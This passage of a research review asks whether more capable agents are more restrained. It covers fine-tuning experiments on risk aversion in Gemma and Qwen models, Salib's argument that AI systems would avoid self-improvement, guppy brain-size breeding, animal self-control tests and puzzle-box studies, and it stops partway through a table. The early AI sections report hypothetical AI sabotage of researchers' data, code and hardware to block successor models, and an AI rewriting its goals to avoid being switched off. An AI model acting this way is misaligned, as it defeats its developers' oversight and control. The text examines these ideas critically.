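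All four models played the character well when they could read the description. After training, the two Gemma models did almost as well without it, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. The Gemma models had no such advantage, and the larger one was too cautious on every question where a gamble was only just worth taking.

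Each family included a smaller and a larger model, and the family made more difference than the size, so these results give little support to the idea that risk aversion comes with capability. Training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. That could be an unwelcome side effect, since an impatient agent has less reason to delay an attempt and values future wages less. However, the choices were hypothetical, and a model that turns down an imaginary long shot may behave differently when the opportunity is real.

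### Reluctance to build a successor

An agent that plans to wait until it is stronger might try to get there sooner by improving itself. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, states the usual view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that a capable agent would see a danger in self-improvement. He reasoned that if people should fear a more intelligent machine whose goals they can't guarantee, so should a machine considering building one.

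His example is an AI whose developers reward it for making paperclips. Copying this reward into a successor won't make the successor safe if the reward counts only the paperclips each machine makes itself, because the two will compete for metal. Sharing a single reward doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Soares also warned, an agent may not end up wanting what its training rewarded. The first AI might come to value bending metal into paperclips, while its successor discovers that casting them is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would have created a powerful rival that wants to cast the metal rather than bend it.

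Salib cites an experiment in which something similar happened. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Whether an agent holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and giving a successor the goals it wants. Salib thought that recognising the risk would come first, because most people can follow the argument, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would then refuse to improve itself further until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AI systems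 would not need to pause, but people would probably solve alignment soon as well. In an interview with Lawfare, he said that the danger of runaway self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

One objection is that changing oneself is different from creating a rival. Salib replied on the Alignment Forum that a changed AI might have different goals and would then want to keep them. Other critics observed that an AI could run faster or on more processors without altering its goals. Salib had conceded that better hardware would be relatively safe for the AI, but he thought that obtaining it might take many steps that people could notice, and that a great increase in speed could change what the AI valued.

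The argument is weaker as a forecast for AI as a whole. Developers want better systems and can build them whether or not the current ones approve, and they already use AI in that work. If an agent declines to design its successor, somebody else may design it. And if only some systems care about preserving their goals, the others will be the first to improve themselves.

Salib pointed out that the fear that makes an AI careful about changing itself would also give it reason to stop people from building its successor. He suggested that such systems might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code and damage their hardware. He thought this sabotage could save humanity from superintelligence, but it is plainly not restraint.

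### Whether prudence can turn into restraint

In Saklakov's model, an aligned agent never confronts people because he gives it a very large or infinite penalty for doing so. This penalty is a choice about the agent's goals, and it would work the same way at any level of ability.

Prudence might conceivably lead an agent to change its own goals so that it becomes more restrained. Suppose an AI expects its makers to switch it off because its aims conflict with theirs. It could promise to respect their interests, but they would realise it had no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. If they can inspect its goals, it may do better to rewrite them so that it really does care about those interests, and it would then hold back even when nobody could stop it. In the waiting example, an agent that is certain of replacement can get only 0.3 by acting now. By its present standards,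 it would gain from any rewrite that kept it running and still achieved more than 0.3 of what it now wants.

Bostrom allowed for something like this when he listed the circumstances in which an agent might change its final goal to make its promises believable. This works only if people can reliably read an AI's goals, because an agent that could fake the change would have no reason to make it.

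## Guppies bred for larger brains

The arguments for persistence and for caution are both about imagined agents. Biologists can study the question more directly by breeding small fish for larger brains and seeing how their behaviour changes. Researchers in Sweden began doing this with guppies in 2011.

Most evidence about brain size and behaviour comes from comparing species, which differ in many other ways. For example, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, point out that a species with few predators may evolve a longer life, which might favour a larger brain. If that species were also bold, the cause could be the lack of predators rather than intelligence. According to *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, current knowledge also does not support a general link between brain size and intelligence across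 species, and guppies do about as well as most mammals and birds in the cylinder test.

### Breeding for brain size

The researchers started with descendants of wild guppies from Trinidad. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed before dissecting both parents. They then calculated how far each brain was above or below the weight expected for a fish of that length. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pairs, roughly the top and bottom fifth. They repeated this in three separate stocks, which gave them three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones.

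After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9%. By the fifth generation, the difference was about 15%, and the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020). Body size did not change.

Because the researchers chose the parents by brain size alone, a behavioural difference between the lines should come from brain size, from another trait influenced by the same genes, or from chance. Three pairs of lines only partly rule out chance, because if a trait drifted at random, all three large-brained lines would end up on the same side of their small-brained partners one time in four. The later studies of brain size used fish from the same six lines, so they don't provide the independent confirmation that a new breeding experiment would.

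The larger brains seem to help with learning. Large-brained females did better in a test involving numbers, and large-brained males in a spatial one. The advantage appears mainly in demanding tasks. When Boussard and colleagues taught females which of two coloured discs hid food, the lines learned equally well.

### Alone in a strange tank

Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, asked whether the lines also differed in personality, meaning behaviour that varies between individuals but stays fairly stable in each one. They gave 72 fish an open-field test, placing each fish alone in a round white dish 22 cm across, with shallow water and no shelter. Software tracked each fish for 15 minutes, and the researchers discarded the first minute.

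A frightened guppy swims fast and straight, often in circles along the wall. The researchers therefore measured habituation by how quickly the distance swum fell. They measured exploration by how quickly the fish's path became more winding, and boldness by the time it spent in the open centre, where a wild guppy would be most exposed.

The table converts their statistical estimates into approximate percentages. Each figure is the change in a measure every time the elapsed time doubled.

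| Measure | Small-brained females | Large-brained females | Small-brained males | Large-brained males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance swum | −19% | −24% | −14% | −19% |
| Turning per centimetre | +21% | +28% | +21% | +28% |
| Time in the centre | +82% | +100% | +87% | +80% |

Large-brained fish of both sexes settled down and began exploring sooner, but only the females were bolder. The small difference in time spent in the centre between large-brained and small-brained males was not statistically significant. Separate swimming tests found no difference in speed or endurance that could explain these results.

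The differences are modest and probably less certain than the reported p-values, below 0.0001, suggest. Those values come from about 3,000 20-second readings of only 72 fish, and the boldness result compares 18 large-brained females with 18 small-brained ones. The analysis allowed for some fish being more active than others throughout, but apparently not for individual fish calming down at different speeds for reasons unrelated to their breeding line. The boldness result is also an increase over time, so it is hard to distinguish from faster habituation.

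To measure stress, the researchers kept other fish under bright light for half an hour in a beaker with 50 ml of water. Large-brained fish of both sexes then had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their bodies (p = 0.02). Fish taken straight from their home tanks showed no such difference.

In the last test, large-brained fish were slower to accept a new food. The guppies were used to eating flakes and brine shrimp at the surface or in open water. For seven days, the researchers offered 48 of them a pellet that sank, so they had to nibble it on the bottom. The estimates imply that a typical small-brained female had about a 90% chance of eating on a given day, compared with about 78% for a large-brained female. For males, the figures were about 42% and 22%.

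### Near a predator

Guppies often swim up to a predator and watch it, a behaviour called predator inspection. Inspection lets them learn what the predator is and whether it is about to attack, but the fish that inspect most readily tend to be eaten first.

Van der Bijl and colleagues tested fish from the same lines after four generations of selection. They put guppies into a tank alone, in pairs or in fours, always with fish of the same sex and line. They then added a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild. In separate trials they used an upturned coffee mug, to check that the fish weren't just reacting to a new object. The guppies inspected the object in 82% of lure trials and 17% of mug trials.

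Large-brained females spent much less time inspecting the lure than small-brained females did (p = 0.003). They made about half as many inspections, and each was about a third shorter. In pairs, they also stayed much further from the lure. Females tested alone showed a similar pattern, but there were too few observations to be confident of it.

In groups of four, large-brained females kept their distance from the lure only at first. They later came closer than small-brained females, especially to the lure's tail, and seemed to use it as a refuge. Small-brained females stayed at a similar distance regardless of group size. The lines did not differ in their response to the mug, and brain size had no detectable effect on males in either trial.

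Because a lure can't kill guppies, a separate experiment used live predators to test whether larger brains helped guppies survive. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, divided 4,800 guppies among six artificial streams, with 200 fish of each sex and brain size in every stream. After six weeks without a predator, they added one pike cichlid to each stream. They counted the survivors every week until week 20 of the experiment, so the guppies faced a predator for about three months.

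Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average than small-brained females. By the end, about 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained females. Among males, 38.3% of the large-brained fish and 40.0% of the small-brained fish were alive, a difference that was not statistically detectable. Predation is the most likely reason for the difference between the females, because only 57 guppies had disappeared before the cichlids arrived, with no sign that either set of lines had lost more.

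The researchers did not systematically record how the cichlids hunted or how the guppies responded. Van der Bijl and colleagues suggest that large-brained females survived better because they made fewer risky inspections. This is plausible, but guppies also learn about danger from shoal-mates that have inspected a predator, and all four kinds of fish shared each stream. Large-brained females may therefore have benefited from inspections by small-brained females. If so, their advantage would shrink in a stream where every female had a large brain.

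### Whether larger brains made the fish better judges of danger

The results for females suggest that larger brains made guppies bolder when there was little threat and more careful near a predator, which would be a form of prudence. The effect of group size fits this reading. Each guppy is less likely to be eaten in a larger shoal, and it was the large-brained females that came closer to the lure in larger shoals.

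However, a guppy dropped into the open-field dish has no shelter and cannot know that no predator is nearby. Kotrschal and colleagues counted time in the centre as boldness because open water is dangerous. The interpretation above therefore holds only if large-brained females realised sooner that nothing would attack them. Their faster habituation supports this, as does their behaviour in groups of four, where they lost their fear of a lure that never moved.

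Fewer inspections may also reflect better judgement rather than greater caution. Van der Bijl and colleagues suggest that large-brained females may need less information to assess a threat or be able to collect it from further away. Such a fish would take fewer risks even if she were as willing to take them as a small-brained fish. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because nobody measured how much each fish had learned about the lure.

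Van der Bijl and colleagues rejected a general difference in boldness as the explanation for their results. Bolder females should have inspected the lure more and come closer to it, but large-brained females inspected it less at every group size. Lower stress should also have weakened their avoidance. The researchers concluded that open-field tests do not predict how guppies respond to predators, and warned against using them to do so.

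#### The males

The results for males are harder to reconcile with this interpretation. Selection enlarged their brains about as much as the females', and large-brained males also learned better, settled down faster and released less cortisol than small-brained males. But they were no bolder in the dish, no more careful near the lure and no more likely to survive.

The researchers offered a different explanation for each of these results. Male guppies range more widely than females, so the dish may have been too small to show differences in how they used space. Males also kept further from the lure than females did, and if all the males were very careful, an effect of brain size would have been hard to detect. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that males bred for larger brains are also more colourful. This may make them easier for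 a cichlid to see and cancel out any survival benefit of a larger brain.

Each explanation is reasonable, but none covers all three results. Bright colours might get a male eaten, for instance, but they don't explain why brain size had no effect on how males behaved near a painted lure. A simpler explanation is that a larger brain changes how guppies respond to danger only in combination with something else about being female. Females have to balance the risk of predators against the need for food more than males do, because food is the main limit on how many young they produce.

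#### The new food

The pellet test also fits the reading poorly. A pellet is no threat, so fish that are bold in safe places should have been quick to try it, but large-brained guppies of both sexes were slower. They may have been more wary of new things, though the coffee mug test showed no sign of this. Kotrschal and colleagues proposed instead that large-brained fish had formed a stronger routine about where and how to feed. They suggested that a routine frees a larger brain for other tasks, but admitted it was puzzling that cleverer fish would adapt less readily.

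If this interpretation is right, the result is only about persistence in a method. A guppy that keeps looking for flakes at the surface while a pellet lies on the bottom is sticking to its usual way of feeding even though it is missing the food.

Boussard and colleagues (2020) found something similar when they tested 96 females with coloured discs. Once the females had learned which colour hid the food, the researchers switched the colours, then repeated the switch ten times. The females had 30 trials and then a two-day break before each new switch. On the first trial after a switch, large-brained females were more likely to choose the old colour. Both groups had done equally well on the last day before the break, so the researchers attributed the difference to better memory, which can make a fish look more stubborn after a switch.

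Large-brained females then learned the new colour faster, so they did not persist with the old one for long. But both groups of females got worse at switching as the reversals went on, and brain size made no detectable difference to this (p = 0.68). An animal that had understood that the colours sometimes swap should have recovered more quickly after each swap. The larger brains therefore seem to have improved memory and learning speed without improving the fish's understanding of how situations change, and it would be unwise to infer that they improve judgement about danger in general.

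#### Lines bred for a larger telencephalon

A second breeding experiment can be used to check whether better cognition generally makes guppies bolder. In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size* (2021), Fong, Rogell and colleagues selected guppies for the size of the telencephalon, a region at the front of the brain that is important for learning and decisions. After five generations, its volume differed by about 10% between the lines. In *Experimental mosaic brain evolution improves main executive function abilities in the guppy*, Triki, Fong and colleagues reported that a larger telencephalon improved the mental processes that control goal-directed behaviour, including working memory and the ability to take a detour to reach a reward.

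These fish were no bolder. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2024), in *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, filmed 120 shoals of eight in an open dish and found no difference in either sex between the lines in how close they came to the centre. The comparison with the earlier open-field test is imperfect because those fish swam alone, and swimming in a group may hide differences in boldness. Still, the result suggests that guppies can become better at demanding mental tasks without becoming bolder, and that the boldness of the large-brained females may have come from something else that changed along with their brains.

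The same shoals did respond differently to danger. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* (Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues, 2025) tested them in a Y-shaped maze with a model cichlid in one arm. Most of the fish in a large-telencephalon shoal had reached the other arm after about 50 seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds for small-telencephalon shoals. Most fish in both sets of lines avoided the predator's arm, and the large-telencephalon shoals were no less likely to go the wrong way first. They also swam faster in the maze, but not in the open dish, and they left the starting area no sooner, so neither general speed nor boldness is a likely explanation.

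## Self-control tests across animal species

Comparisons between species cover a far wider range of brains and abilities than the guppy breeding experiments. *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on one or both of two inhibitory control tasks. Species with larger brains did better, which seems to support the idea that cleverer animals are better at holding back.

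### The 36-species study

The psychologist Jean Piaget devised the first test, the A-not-B task, for infants. An animal watches an experimenter hide food in container A and finds it there, three times in a row. The experimenter then puts the food in A again, moves it to container B in full view, and lets the animal search. An animal that looks in A has apparently failed to suppress a habit. In the 2014 study, 344 animals of 27 species took this test, with only one test trial each.

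In the second test, the transparent cylinder, 439 animals of 32 species first learned to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. The experimenter then replaced the tube with a transparent one. An animal failed a trial if it touched the front of the tube first, even if it then went round and got the food. Its score was the percentage of ten trials that it passed.

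Among the 23 species that took both tests, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other (r = 0.53, after allowing for similarities between closely related species). The researchers averaged the two scores and compared the result with several possible explanations. Brain volume was the best predictor, explaining 43% to 60% of the variation between species in the cylinder task and the average score. Brain volume adjusted for body size explained only 3% of the variation in the average score.

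Brain volume strongly predicted scores on the A-not-B task only when the researchers left out the Asian elephants. The elephants had the largest brains in the study but the lowest score, because all five failed. Five animals with one trial each are little evidence about elephants, but the other non-primate species also showed no clear relationship between brain volume and score on this task.

The researchers looked at diet and social life only in primates. Species that ate more kinds of food did better, while the share of fruit in the diet and group size made no detectable difference. Brain volume and variety of diet together accounted for about four fifths of the variation in primates' average scores, and each still predicted scores when the other was held constant. The link with diet may exist because flexible animals are quicker to try new foods when their usual ones run out, or because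 a varied diet makes it easier to feed a large brain.

Brain volume is only a rough measure of capability. Field reports of wild primates link self-control to capability more directly. MacLean and colleagues found that primate species that scored higher on self-control tests also had more reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others and tactical deception, after adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species.

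### High scores from small brains

Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the genus that includes crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The ravens made no mistakes. Lucon-Xiccato, Gatto and Bisazza (2017), in *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks*, tested ten ornamental guppies. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, tested 33 great tits. The table compares these results with some from 2014.

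| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct cylinder trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Dog | 87 | 79% |
| Capuchin monkey | 67 | 96% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Song sparrow | 1.1 | 27% |
| Great tit | 0.4 | 61% or 80%, depending on experience |
| Zebra finch | 0.4 | 52% |
| Guppy | under 0.01 | 53% |

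Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas in self-control tests, although a gorilla's brain is about 94 times as large. Brain volume still predicted scores among the ten bird species tested by 2016, as it had among primates. It does not work for comparing birds with primates, perhaps because the forebrains of some birds hold many more neurons than expected for their size.

These results are stronger evidence against brain volume as a measure of capability than against a link between capability and inhibition. Crows and ravens are among the best animal problem-solvers, and great tits are unusually good at learning new ways to find food. If clever animals have better inhibition, these are the small-brained species most likely to do well.

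The guppies are harder to explain in this way. They scored 53%, not far below the average of 63% for the mammals and birds in the 2014 study, or 58% without the apes. The fish went on to do 50 trials each and got 58% right overall, with no sign of improvement. Although they needed an average of 17.5 training trials with the opaque tube, and individual fish varied widely, a fish that always swam straight at the food would have scored zero.

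### What a score depends on

An animal may touch the front of the cylinder because it can't stop itself, or because it doesn't know that something it can see through can be solid. Isaksson and colleagues separated these explanations by housing some of their great tits with a transparent cylinder, with no food in it, for two days before training. Those 11 birds got 80% right, while the other 22 got 61% right. Half of the 22 had lived with a flat transparent wall, which made no difference. The inexperienced birds improved steadily, and by the seventh trial nearly all of them were passing.

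Two days with a plastic tube probably did not change how impulsive the great tits were, so a good part of the difference between species could come from the animals' earlier experience. Kabadayi and colleagues re-examined the 2014 data and found that four of the seven bird species had improved over their ten trials, as the inexperienced great tits did. The crows, ravens and jackdaws in their own study had lived with transparent objects since they were young. These birds made few mistakes, and some of those did not look impulsive. A bird that nudged the tube or examined how it was fixed down failed the trial, just as it would have if it had lunged at the food.

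Parrots raise the same doubt. They solve difficult problems and have large brains for birds, but African grey parrots and three species of macaw did poorly on the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, which reported these results, raises the possibility that the task measures this ability poorly in parrots.

Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that researchers often assume, without checking, that these tests measure inhibition. Hunger can lower a score, because a hungry animal finds it harder to hold back from food. Some tests are also too easy or too hard to show differences, so great apes' measured self-control depends on the task. They score almost perfectly on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks, but pass only 24% of trials in a task with two swing doors, where pushing the door in front of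 the food knocks the food out of reach.

If inhibition is a single ability, an individual that does well on one test should do well on others. A later analysis of the 2014 data, which Loyant and colleagues cite, found no correlation between the two tasks among individual animals; the correlation of 0.53 was between species. But one trial of the A-not-B task is an unreliable measure of one animal's ability, so the analysis could easily have missed a real correlation between individuals. Averaging over a dozen or so animals gives a more reliable figure for a species.

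Studies that test the same animals repeatedly have had mixed results. Rhesus macaques performed consistently over two-week intervals, and magpies that did well on the cylinder task as juveniles also did well as adults. However, North Island robins tested a year apart did not keep their ranking.

Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017), in *Measures of Dogs' Inhibitory Control Abilities Do Not Correlate across Tasks*, used more tests than the 2014 study and still found that dogs' scores on one task did not predict their scores on another. They tested 67 pet dogs on up to five tasks, and only 35 dogs completed all five. The tasks required a dog to find the open side of a transparent box, to turn away from visible food and press a buzzer behind it, to ignore an empty cup between two full ones, to switch to a different object once the first stopped earning food, and to wait for a better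 reward.

Brucks and colleagues then looked at the dogs' behaviour in more detail and found three patterns, which they called persistency, compulsivity and decision speed. So tests meant to measure self-control were partly measuring how long a dog kept at something. However, according to Loyant and colleagues, a study of 552 dogs found that results on the cylinder task and two other detour tasks were correlated. Detour tasks may therefore share something that tasks involving habits or waiting don't.

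### Whether only monkeys and apes pass the A-not-B task

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the 2014 results to see which groups of animals did better than chance. On the A-not-B task, only monkeys and apes did. Birds, rodents, and lemurs and their relatives did no better than picking one of the three containers at random. On the cylinder task, the major groups did not differ significantly.

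They concluded that the two tasks measure different things. In their view, an animal solves the cylinder task by working out how to get round a barrier, an ability that helps it find food and is common among mammals and birds. The A-not-B task requires it to drop a habit immediately, which they think only monkeys and apes can do because they have a region at the front of the brain that other animals lack.

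The evidence for such a sharp division is thin. Very few bird or rodent species took the A-not-B task, so their failure to beat chance may only reflect how few were tested. The task also requires animals to follow a human hand. Loyant and colleagues reported that New Caledonian crows trained to track rewards moved by a person did about as well as primates on the task, while crows trained on an unrelated task did worse. Kabadayi and colleagues also objected that the 2014 study counted a search in the middle container as a failure of inhibition, although food had never been there and animals could not have formed a habit of searching it.

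Dunbar and Shultz also disagreed with the 2014 study, which had found no effect of group size. Among primates, they found that A-not-B scores correlated with larger groups and longer daily journeys, while cylinder scores correlated more with diet. They suggested that primates need self-control to keep a group together, for example by stopping to rest with the others while still hungry.

Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry because earlier analyses had found it made no difference. But MacLean and colleagues had found that closely related species usually got similar scores. If several related monkey species all live in large groups and all do well, they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and counting each species separately would exaggerate the evidence.

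### Waiting for a better reward

Delay-of-gratification tests, in which an animal can take a poor reward now or wait for a better one, count as tests of self-control by Beran's definition, unlike the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. Brucks, Petelle and colleagues (2021), in *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, tested 28 parrots, including the same species that had done badly on the cylinder task.

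Each parrot could see a sunflower seed and a piece of walnut on a slowly rotating tray. All the parrots preferred walnut. The seed came within reach after five seconds and stayed there, while the walnut arrived later. If the parrot took the seed, the experimenter pulled the tray away. The delay began at five seconds and rose in steps to 60. A parrot moved up a step after waiting successfully on at least four of ten trials in two consecutive sessions.

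| Species | Average longest delay | Best individual |
|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | 29 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Great green macaw | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Blue-headed macaw | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Blue-throated macaw | 8 seconds | 30 seconds |

When the walnut came first, the parrots took it immediately on almost every trial, and when both rewards were seeds, they usually took the first, so they were not just following a rule to take whatever came second. Parrots that spent more of the delay pacing or chewing things were more likely to wait for the walnut.

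In earlier experiments that Brucks and colleagues list, ravens waited up to 160 seconds for better food, chimpanzees 480, long-tailed macaques 600 and carrion crows 640. These times are not a reliable ranking of the species. One African grey parrot waited 15 minutes when a person told it to "wait", 18 times as long as the best of its species waited in the tray test. In most of the earlier experiments, the animal had to hold the worse food and then hand it back, which may be easier or harder than leaving a seed alone.

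Beran describes a fairer comparison by Stevens (2014), which held the method more constant across 13 primate species choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Species with larger bodies, larger brains, longer lives and larger home ranges waited longer, while group size and brain size relative to the body did not predict how long they waited. Because these traits go together, the result can't show that a larger brain makes an animal more patient. A small animal burns energy quickly and may not live long, so it has more to lose by waiting and might take the early reward even if it were able to wait.

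Choosing to wait is also different from managing to wait. In one task that Beran describes, a monkey or ape first chooses between a small amount of food now and a larger amount that builds up piece by piece within its reach. If it eats anything, no more arrives. Capuchin monkeys often chose the larger amount but started eating too early, and ended up with less than the small reward they had turned down. Chimpanzees more often waited for all of it. The capuchins had done almost as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder task, but were apparently worse at keeping to a choice they had made.

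### What the animals were holding back for

Primate species with larger brains tend to be better at suppressing a movement that would get in the way of a reward, and the same is probably true of birds. Capable species such as ravens can also do this despite having small brains. There is less evidence that one general ability explains performance on all these tests, and much less that individuals who are better at one kind of inhibition are better at the others.

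Even a strong link between capability and inhibition would not mean that capable animals are more cautious. An animal that passes the cylinder task wants the food just as much as one that fails. It goes round to the end of the tube instead of pushing at the front, which is a more effective way to get the food. An animal that searches container A after watching the food move to B persists with a method that no longer gets it the food. Loyant and colleagues give the example of a stalking wolf, which has to hold back from pouncing until it is close enough to its prey. A wolf with poor inhibitory control would catch less.

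An animal can also inhibit an impulse out of prudence, without any concern for others. A low-ranking monkey may leave food alone until a dominant one has gone, because taking it earlier would invite an attack. Deception also involves no such concern, and it often requires an animal to suppress what it would otherwise do, which is consistent with the link between test scores and reports of tactical deception.

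Dunbar and Shultz describe field experiments that come closer to showing restraint. Male hamadryas baboons did not challenge a rival for his female if she was showing close interest in him, even when they knew from experience that they could beat him. Fear of losing alone doesn't explain why a male would avoid a fight he knows he can win, but he may still be protecting himself, because even a winner can get hurt, and a female who prefers the other male may be hard to keep.

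Researchers have come close to separating restraint from prudence by testing whether dogs leave forbidden food alone when their owner is watching and when the owner is not. Such social tests appeared in only about 4% of the papers in Loyant and colleagues' review. In the cylinder and A-not-B tasks, the experimenter wants the animal to have the food, so even a perfect score is not evidence of restraint.

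## Puzzle boxes and persistence in wild and captive animals

In the cylinder task, an animal fails if it pushes at the barrier between it and the food, whereas a puzzle box usually rewards an animal for working at it until it opens. The researcher puts food inside, closes the box with one or more latches, and films each animal that comes to it. Researchers measure neophobia by how long the animal takes to touch the box, and persistence by how long it spends working on it. They also count the different actions it tries, such as biting, pushing and pawing, and record whether it gets the food. Researchers often treat success as a sign of intelligence, so these tests seem well suited to showing whether cleverer animals are more persistent.

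### Hyenas and other carnivores

Benson-Amram and Holekamp (2012), in *Innovative problem solving by wild spotted hyenas*, used a steel box that held meat behind a sliding bolt. Only nine of the 62 hyenas tested opened it, though most had many chances. The successful hyenas tried more kinds of action than the rest, and hyenas that touched the box soon after first seeing it did better. Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and colleagues (2017), in *Motivational Factors Underlying Problem Solving*, list this experiment as one of several, on animals from great tits to meerkats, that linked success to time spent on the task. Boldness, variety of actions and persistence were all associated with success, but nine successful animals are too few to show which mattered most.

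If success reflects a lasting ability, the same hyenas should succeed each time. Johnson-Ulrich, Holekamp and Hambrick (2020), in *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts*, gave 72 wild hyenas a box with four different doors. Once a hyena had opened the same door in three out of four consecutive trials, the researchers blocked that door so the hyena had to find another way in. In 694 trials, 23 hyenas opened the box at least once, and 11 of them opened all four doors.

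The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in success came from consistent differences between hyenas, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure was 0.40 across the four doors and 0.18 across repeated trials. It was 0.93 for consecutive trials less than a day apart, but only 0.10 for trials at least 17 days apart, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure for adults was also not distinguishable from zero, but the analysis included only seven adults.

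Johnson-Ulrich and colleagues concluded that problem-solving is a stable, general trait in hyenas, but their results seem to support a weaker claim. A hyena that opens the box in the morning will probably open it again that afternoon, but this may be because it is hungry that day or has no rivals nearby. They also left the 49 hyenas that never opened the box out of the analysis, since including them would have inflated the estimates. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about the difference between hyenas that can open such a box and those that can't.

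Benson-Amram also led a much broader comparison, *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (2016), which tested 140 zoo animals from 39 species. Each had 30 minutes to slide a bolt on a box scaled to its body size. According to Scientific American, 49 animals from 23 species succeeded. Species with large brains for their body size did better, whereas relative brain size had explained very little in the 36-species study of inhibition. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* adds that carnivores with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. Among songbirds and their relatives, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that both measures of brain size were associated with success.

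Every carnivore had the same 30 minutes, but some could spend much more of that time working than others. Larger-brained species may have found the solution faster, been less afraid of the box, or kept trying for longer. Adjusting the results for working time would only partly separate these explanations, because an animal that finds the solution has no reason to keep working.

### Raccoons and possums

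Two recent studies of wild animals reached different conclusions about whether trying varied actions or persisting matters more for solving puzzle boxes. Stanton, Cooley-Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, tested 35 raccoons in Laramie, Wyoming. Their wooden box had 24 small doors with food behind each one, all fastened with the same kind of bolt. Eight raccoons learned to open the box, defined as opening at least three doors. The best statistical model of success used only the number of different actions a raccoon tried on its first visit. Adding age, sex or time spent working on the box did not improve the model.

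However, the researchers recorded working time in four bands, the longest of which covered everything over about 30 seconds. A raccoon that worked for 40 seconds and one that worked for ten minutes therefore counted as equally persistent. The researchers also couldn't measure hesitation, because they didn't know when each raccoon had first noticed the box.

Harris, Wat and colleagues left simpler boxes out overnight for wild possums on a university campus in Sydney for *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused* (2023). The possums had to lift a flap or slide a lid to reach sultanas, and nine of 33 first attempts failed. Possums that spent a larger share of their visit working on the box were more likely to succeed (p = 0.002), while the variety of their actions made no detectable difference. On the flap lid, possums that switched between actions more often took longer to succeed, presumably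 because lifting the lid was the best solution and anything else wasted time.

The possum result depends on how the researchers defined a visit. A visit ended when the possum opened the box or began a break of at least two minutes. A possum that had not yet opened the box could look around for a minute without ending the visit, whereas success ended the visit before the possum could get distracted. Spending a smaller share of the visit working may therefore have been a result of failure as well as a cause of it.

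Of the possums that failed their first attempt, 60% were watching for danger in its last second. Harris and colleagues concluded that these possums had switched from feeding to keeping themselves safe, and that their failure didn't show they couldn't solve the problem. They cite a study of captive-reared pheasants in which differences in motivation were enough to explain differences in success. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of research on dogs, mentions that the researchers who tested meerkats were also unsure whether their animals had succeeded through cleverness or persistence.

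Comparisons of captive and wild animals provide more evidence that success depends on more than ability. *A comparison of innovative problem-solving abilities between wild and captive spotted hyaenas* (Benson-Amram, Weldele and Holekamp, 2013) found that captive hyenas did better than wild ones. Harris and colleagues attribute this to the captive hyenas being less afraid of new things and more exploratory. About 65% of captive raccoons solved a puzzle box in an earlier study, compared with 23% of raccoons in Laramie. But wild Mexican jays solved problems faster than captive ones.

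Some raccoons in Laramie that had failed to open the first box learned to open a second one. It had four kinds of latch, one of them easier than the original bolt. Seven of 31 raccoons learned to open more than one kind, and three of the seven had never solved the first box. Stanton and colleagues think that success with the easy latch motivated them to try the others.

### How persistence gets into measures of ability

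If working longer makes success more likely, and researchers measure ability by success, then persistent animals will tend to look able. The test itself therefore creates some correlation between persistence and measured ability. The table illustrates this with three invented animals. Each has a fixed chance of opening the box in any minute it works, which represents its skill, and a time limit after which it gives up.

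| Animal | Chance of opening the box per minute | Gives up after | Chance of success | Average time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2 minutes | 10% | 2 minutes |
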